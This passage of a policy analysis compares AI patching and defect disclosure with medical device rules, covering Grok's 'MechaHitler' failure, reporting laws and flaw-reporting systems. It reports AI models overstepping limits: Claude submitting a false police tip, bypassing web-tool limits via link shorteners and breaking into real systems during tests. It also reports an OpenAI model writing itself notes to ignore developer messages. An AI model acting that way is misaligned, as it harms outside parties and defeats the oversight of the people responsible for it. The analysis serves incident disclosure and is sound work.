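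Those measures did not prevent the worst failure. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, xAI updated code that fed into Grok, which brought old instructions back into use. These included a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and directions to match the tone of the post it was answering. On July 8 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. The company found the responsible lines by removing instructions and testing the result, then deleted the old code and restructured the system, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

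xAI's May promises were aimed at employees who edit the prompt without permission. By the company's account, the July instructions came in with a code update, so a rule that covered only edits to the prompt could have missed them. The public record failed too. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about political correctness did not appear anywhere in the history of prompts that xAI had published. He suggested that xAI make its public copy update automatically whenever a new prompt goes into use.

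### Sorting four changes

No regulator sorts AI patches by urgency. The table applies the logic of the device rules to four changes the provider of a hosted model might make. The time limits are only illustrations.

| Change | Route | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| New filter for a known attack | Release now and report | The provider measures wrongly blocked requests within a week; the filter lapses after 30 days unless it passes a full test |
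| Tightened system prompt | Release under a prior plan | A second person reviews the text, the provider runs fixed tests and releases in stages, and set limits trigger a reversal |
| Rollback to a recent version | Release now and report | The provider lists the faults that will return and keeps later security fixes where it can |
| Retrained snapshot | Test and notify first | The provider tests for side effects and tells customers before it moves them |

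A filter against a known attack should go out at once because the harm is already happening and the provider can switch the filter off in minutes. However, the filter will also block some harmless requests. Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day, of which 200 use a newly published attack, and a quickly built filter stops 95% of the attacks but wrongly blocks 0.1% of everything else. Each day it stops 190 attacks and blocks about 10,000 harmless requests, so about 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

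If the provider instead spent three days refining the filter, 570 more attacks would succeed and about 30,000 more harmless requests would be answered, or roughly 53 for each attack. Blocking that many harmless requests to stop one attack is worthwhile if the attack would produce instructions for a weapon, but probably not if it would make the model swear. The provider's customers would not all agree on which attacks justify it, and the provider decides for them. The 30-day limit is there because temporary filters tend to stay in place, since the press reports successful attacks but not harmless requests that were blocked, such as a biology student's.

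A tightened system prompt is as easy to reverse as a filter, but it affects every conversation, including those unrelated to the fault. A few old lines were enough to cause the July failure at xAI, and the line that Anthropic had to remove from Claude Code had passed weeks of internal tests. A provider could prepare for such edits by writing down which tests every new prompt must pass, how many users see it at first and what result would make the provider withdraw it. The plan should cover any change to the text the model receives, whether somebody edits the prompt or a code update brings in old instructions.

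A plan for "prompt edits that improve safety" would cover nearly every instruction a company might write, because a system prompt can contain anything. Only the tests would then stand in the way of a harmful edit, and OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o. Even so, a plan that required a second reviewer would have caught the February and May changes to Grok, if xAI had enforced it. In an emergency like OpenAI's on April 27, the provider should be able to release the prompt first, as it would a filter, and run the planned tests afterwards.

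Rollbacks should also be quick, because the old version has already served real users and the provider has a record of how it behaves, which it cannot have for a newly written fix. For similar reasons, device makers can usually restore software to its cleared specification without a new submission.

But a rollback also restores the old version's flaws. If the withdrawn update had closed a security hole, the rollback reopens it, and by then attackers may know where it is. The provider can put its newer filters in front of the old weights, but it may never have run that combination, so its experience with the old version is weaker evidence that the rollback is safe. Customers who rewrote their prompts for the new version may find that their products fail on the old one. The fast route should therefore cover only rollbacks to a recent version, and only if the provider can block any known critical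 flaw in that version some other way.

Sometimes there is no earlier version worth returning to. Users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to praise Hitler within a day of its public release in 2016, and Microsoft took it down, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI also switched Grok off before repairing it. Providers should also prepare to take a model offline, particularly if hospitals or emergency services use it.

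A retrained snapshot should wait, even if its only purpose is to remove a dangerous behaviour, because narrow training can have side effects that don't show up in average scores. Customers also need time to run their own tests. The provider can show them exactly which requests a filter blocked, but it has no such list for new weights.

The case against waiting is that some faults are in the weights, and no filter can catch them reliably. Flattery is one, because a filter would have to recognise undeserved praise in an otherwise normal reply. Every week of testing leaves users with a model the provider knows is harmful. OpenAI's prompt change shows that an interim measure can still help, though the company claimed only that it reduced much of the harm. If an interim measure fails and no good older version exists, the provider may have to choose between releasing the snapshot early to a small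 share of users and withdrawing the model. It should also set itself a deadline, because otherwise it could leave a known fault in place indefinitely and say it was still testing. The FDA's 60 days is a reasonable outer limit.

### When every change is a safety patch

If safety patches get a faster route, companies will be tempted to use the label for other changes. Few would have to lie, because a change that reduces harm can also serve the company's interests. Making a model refuse more often, for example, can reduce both harm and legal risk. Anthropic's restriction on Fable 5's help with AI development could limit a dangerous use, but it could also slow competitors. An employee at xAI could have described the February change to Grok as a measure against misinformation.

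Device law guards against this by defining the fast routes narrowly. The FDA's 2016 guidance generally excuses changes that manufacturers make "solely" to strengthen cybersecurity, and the supplement for early safety changes requires new information about a danger. An AI rule could borrow both ideas. To use the fast route, a provider would have to name the fault, say when it learned of it, keep the evidence and release the patch by itself. It could not then add a new personality or a cheaper model to the same update.

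Some patches would still be hard to classify. A rule that allowed only changes that restrict the model, on the theory that restrictions rarely create new dangers, would have let through the February change to Grok, which hid criticism of the company's owner. Restrictions can also do direct harm, as when a filter against overdose advice blocks a patient's message to a clinic.

Publishing the evidence immediately could help attackers, so a provider might give it to a regulator in confidence and publish it once the fix had worked for a while. The regulator would need enough staff to read it. The 30-day limit is easier to enforce because nobody has to judge the provider's motives. To keep the change longer, a provider would have to put it through the ordinary tests. A provider that had misused the safety-patch label would gain a month at most, as long as it could not release the same patch again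 under a new name.

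## What should developers disclose when a model proves defective?

A provider that patches or withdraws a model knows more about the fault than anyone outside the company. Whether it must disclose the fault depends partly on whether the fault counts as a defect. For a medical device, the specification and the claims on the label usually determine what counts. A general-purpose model has no specification, so a disclosure rule needs other criteria.

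### Defects without a specification

| Kind of defect | Yardstick | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broken commitment | What the provider published about the model | A provider promises that the weights behind a fixed name will never change, then changes them |
| Regression | The version the model replaced | A new snapshot translates medicine labels less accurately |
| Dangerous behaviour | Harm to people, whatever the provider promised | GPT-4o's flattery, which made OpenAI withdraw an update in 2025 |
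| Degraded service | The same model when it runs properly | A server fault corrupts some answers |

An AI provider's published commitments are the closest equivalent to a device label, but a provider can avoid breaking commitments by making fewer of them. Dangerous behaviour therefore has to count as a defect even if the provider promised nothing about it. Providers will sometimes reply that the behaviour was intended, as iRhythm did when the FDA objected to the limit on its heart monitor's transmissions.

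*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader term "flaw" for conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Because it includes implicit policies, the definition covers dangers that no company policy mentions, though people will disagree about what an unwritten policy forbids. Longpre and colleagues accept that any definition involves a choice about which AI behaviour is acceptable.

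Developers need a threshold for disclosing regressions, because nearly every update breaks some answers. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) argue that reports about machine learning models should meet a standard of statistical validity, which reports of ordinary security holes do not need to meet. Suppose a pharmacist finds that a new snapshot mistranslates 3 of 20 medicine labels and the old one mistranslated 1. That difference could easily be due to chance. If the new snapshot gets 30 of 200 wrong and the old one 12, the error rate has risen by nine percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 15. The pharmacist can run this test only while the old snapshot is available, so a provider that retires it quickly prevents users from collecting this evidence.

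Organisers at the DEF CON 32 hacking conference in 2024 tested a way to supply the missing specification. They gave participants a model card stating the model's purpose and what counted as in scope, asked for statistically valid reports, and had an independent panel settle disputes.

### What the law requires developers to report

California's SB 53, which is already in force, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute lists four:

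- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person is injured or dies as a result;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person is injured or dies;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

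Members of the public can also report these incidents (Goodwin, 2025). State officials may pass a report on to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Fisher Phillips, also a law firm, says the state must begin issuing anonymised annual reports by January 1, 2027.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same date and gives developers less time to report incidents. According to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk information, a report must contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. IRMI's list does not include the model's version, and the FDA's MAUDE database has no version field either. New York can accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own, according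 to Davis Polk.

In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but it will have little effect until the delayed rules for those systems start to apply. For AI that is itself a medical device, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and injuries fall under the device rules. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must already report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code of Practice sets deadlines for its signatories.

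| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device rules | Device makers; hospitals for deaths and serious injuries | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either | Makers: 30 days, or 5 work days for urgent public danger | FDA and, through MAUDE, the public |
| EU device rules | Device makers | Much the same | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for urgent public danger | National authorities; the public sees notices of corrections |
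| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | State officials; anonymised annual reports for the public |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, largely delayed | Providers of high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | National authorities |
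| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | As for Article 73, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a security breach; 2 for infrastructure | AI Office and national authorities |

Most AI deadlines are as short as the device deadlines or shorter, but the AI triggers are much narrower. Three of California's four triggers apply only after somebody has been hurt, and the catastrophic one covers only very large-scale harm. The European rules start at serious harm to one person. Only device law generally covers a malfunction that has not yet hurt anyone.

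Suppose a software fault makes a chatbot give wrong drug doses for three days, and the provider fixes it without learning of any injury. If the chatbot were a medical device, its maker would have to report the fault to the FDA within 30 days, because it could seriously injure someone if it happened again. None of the AI rules in the table would require a report. If the fault had put one user in hospital, a signatory of the Code would probably have to report it within 15 days, but California would still not require the developer to report it.

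### Claude's degraded answers in 2025

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers were getting worse. Anthropic traced the decline to three faults in its infrastructure. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the faults sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some outputs, and made the system select lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

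Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's notices about two of the bugs. One affected "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and its impact grew from August 29. The other affected some Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 requests from August 26 to September 5. On September 12, Anthropic said the second bug had also affected the older Opus 3, according to its status page, *Model output quality* (2025). Anthropic published its full technical account on September 17, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

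InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic was slow to notice the bugs partly because users' complaints at first looked like normal variation in performance. Hospitals would have the same difficulty telling the wrist-fracture program's extra misses from normal variation.

No current AI law would have required Anthropic to publish any of this. Its notices were still more useful to customers than many device reports are, because they named the models and the dates. A company that had used Sonnet 4 to draft contracts in August knew that it might have to recheck them, but it could not tell from the notices which answers the bugs had degraded. A provider that records which server handled each request might be able to identify those answers for customers, much as Philips offered to reprocess old heart recordings after its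 software fault. A good notice would also state the share of requests affected, the kinds of task affected and the date of the fix.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) sorts Claude's actions into four groups: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that a token or fee was supposed to protect, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies.

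The case that drew most attention took place on July 18. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in the tip form, indicating it might have information about a killing. The police learned of the tip on October 7, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

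Anthropic judged that all these cases had minimal real-world impact. It notified each agency involved, briefed the White House and began changing its training. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

The false tip fits none of the reporting triggers in the table. Even the device rules might not have covered it, because they concern injury and nobody was injured. The harm from a false tip is that it wastes detectives' time. The device rules were also written on the assumption that the people at risk are patients, whom a hospital can warn. An AI model that acts on the web can affect people who have never used it, so the provider should have a duty to tell them directly. If Anthropic had warned the police in July, they could have looked for the tip at once.

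A reporting deadline would not have solved the problem alone, because it usually runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how late that can be. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case in them, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, but found nothing else as serious.

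### OpenAI's voluntary deadlines

An incident involving OpenAI's models is just as hard to classify. The company's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, and Reuters reported that its leaders had known for weeks without disclosing it. OpenAI replied that the field had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI had signed the EU's Code of Practice, which does set deadlines, but acknowledges that the incident does not fit the Code's categories cleanly.

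On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing safety incidents. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and safety staff then sort it. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company will take up to six business days to publish a case that is ready for disclosure and up to 12 if the case needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually involving outside parties, will take longer. Employees who want to disclose an incident and are overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

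These periods are shorter than the FDA's 30 days, and the reports are public. The framework also covers behaviour that has harmed nobody. One of the first six reports concerned an unreleased model that wrote instructions to itself, in its own working summaries, to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. This behaviour comes close to California's trigger for deception, but a developer could reasonably conclude that it did not materially raise catastrophic risk.

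OpenAI decides which cases qualify and how long each investigation should take, and nobody outside the company can check these decisions. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six reports as covering behaviour OpenAI had observed in the previous six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October. If both are right, OpenAI, like Anthropic, noticed some incidents months after they happened.

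### Reports from outside the company

Users and independent researchers often find faults that a company's own tests miss. At a 2024 workshop, AI and security researchers called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better ways to share findings, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Longpre and colleagues have since built a system along those lines, FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations.

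The researchers first compared 12 existing reporting systems and found little consistency. Three let reporters stay anonymous, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Developers told the researchers that to fix a fault they need to know the model's version, how the user accessed it (for example, through the API or a company's app) and the user's location, but most of the systems collected only the model's name.

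The FLARE-AI form for reporting flaws has six required questions and an optional longer version with up to 30. It produces a machine-readable report and suggests who should receive it. Many flaws affect several companies' models at once, and filling in separate forms for a dozen organisations might take a researcher a day or more. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon, which has long handled software flaws shared by several vendors, can receive FLARE-AI reports. Its staff would review a report, contact every affected company and, where appropriate, give the flaw a public identification number.

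The AI flaw-reporting system was still a demonstration when it launched in July 2026. It delivered reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). Nobody has yet shown that it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Researchers also need protection from the companies they report on. A researcher who tests a model's safeguards may break its terms of use, lose their account or face a lawsuit under US anti-hacking and copyright laws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies commit not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow established practices for disclosing security flaws, and not to close their accounts. Its main condition is that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies.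 The second commitment is harder to keep, because a researcher's requests can look exactly like an attacker's. A provider could ask researchers to register, but some would then lose their anonymity.

### Shared incident databases

Several public collections of AI incidents already exist, including the AI Incident Database, which numbers each incident and gathers the published reports about it. One entry, about Claude Opus 4.7 compromising a company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, had 16 reports. Another, alleging that at least 10,000 chatbots promoted eating disorders or self-harm or sexualised minors, had one. The number of reports in this database, as in the FDA's device database MAUDE, thus depends on publicity, and nobody can calculate a rate of harm from it.

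The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor with AI-written summaries, such as *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). In October 2024, MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, started a scheme for businesses to securely share information about attacks on their AI systems, according to IT Brew (2024). These collections can show what has gone wrong, but they depend on journalists and volunteers, so they will tend to miss faults like the errors in Claude's servers unless the provider announces them.

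### Four objections to disclosure

One objection is that disclosure helps attackers. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The FDA wants device makers to warn customers of a serious security flaw even before a patch is ready, since a hospital can disconnect the device. Customers of a hosted model can do much less to protect themselves, and the provider can often add a filter the same day, so it makes more sense for the provider to fix the flaw before publishing. If other companies' models share the flaw, early publication by one provider would expose the rest, which is the best argument for a coordinator like the one at Carnegie Mellon. The coordinator's files could attract attackers, so FLARE-AI does not store the reports centrally.

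Services this large could generate a flood of trivial reports. If one in 10,000 of a product's 500 million users complained each month, the provider would receive 50,000 complaints. To limit the volume, medical device regulators ask for less detail about minor events. The FDA accepts quarterly summaries of some malfunctions, and EU law requires a report when less serious incidents become significantly more frequent. An AI provider could likewise send a regulator monthly counts by model version and type of fault, and file individual reports only for serious harm.

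Companies also fear that a report will become evidence against them in court. Under the FDA's reporting rule, filing a report is not an admission that the device caused the harm. Lawmakers could easily add the same provision to AI laws. Victims could still use the facts in the report, and they should be able to. A developer that reports promptly would therefore still have some reason to worry about lawsuits, so the penalty for hiding an incident has to be larger than the likely cost of disclosing it.

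Commercial secrecy justifies leaving some details out of a public notice, but not keeping whole reports secret, as California does. The FDA publishes device recalls without revealing trade secrets, and nothing in Anthropic's notices about Sonnet 4 would have helped a competitor build a better model. Companies may be more reluctant to share flaws with one another, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence of such sharing.

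Experience with medical devices suggests that underreporting is a bigger danger than overreporting. Most AI devices have no adverse event reports, and Ren and colleagues found none for about half of the recalled ones. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, thinks many AI flaws have probably gone unreported too. Developers also have an incentive not to look for defects. Anthropic searched its records, published what it found and got headlines about a false murder tip, while a company that never searched would have had nothing to announce. Any duty to report defects should therefore include a duty to search for them. Regulators could require providers to sample their logs for specified faults at set intervals and to publish how much they searched along with what they found.
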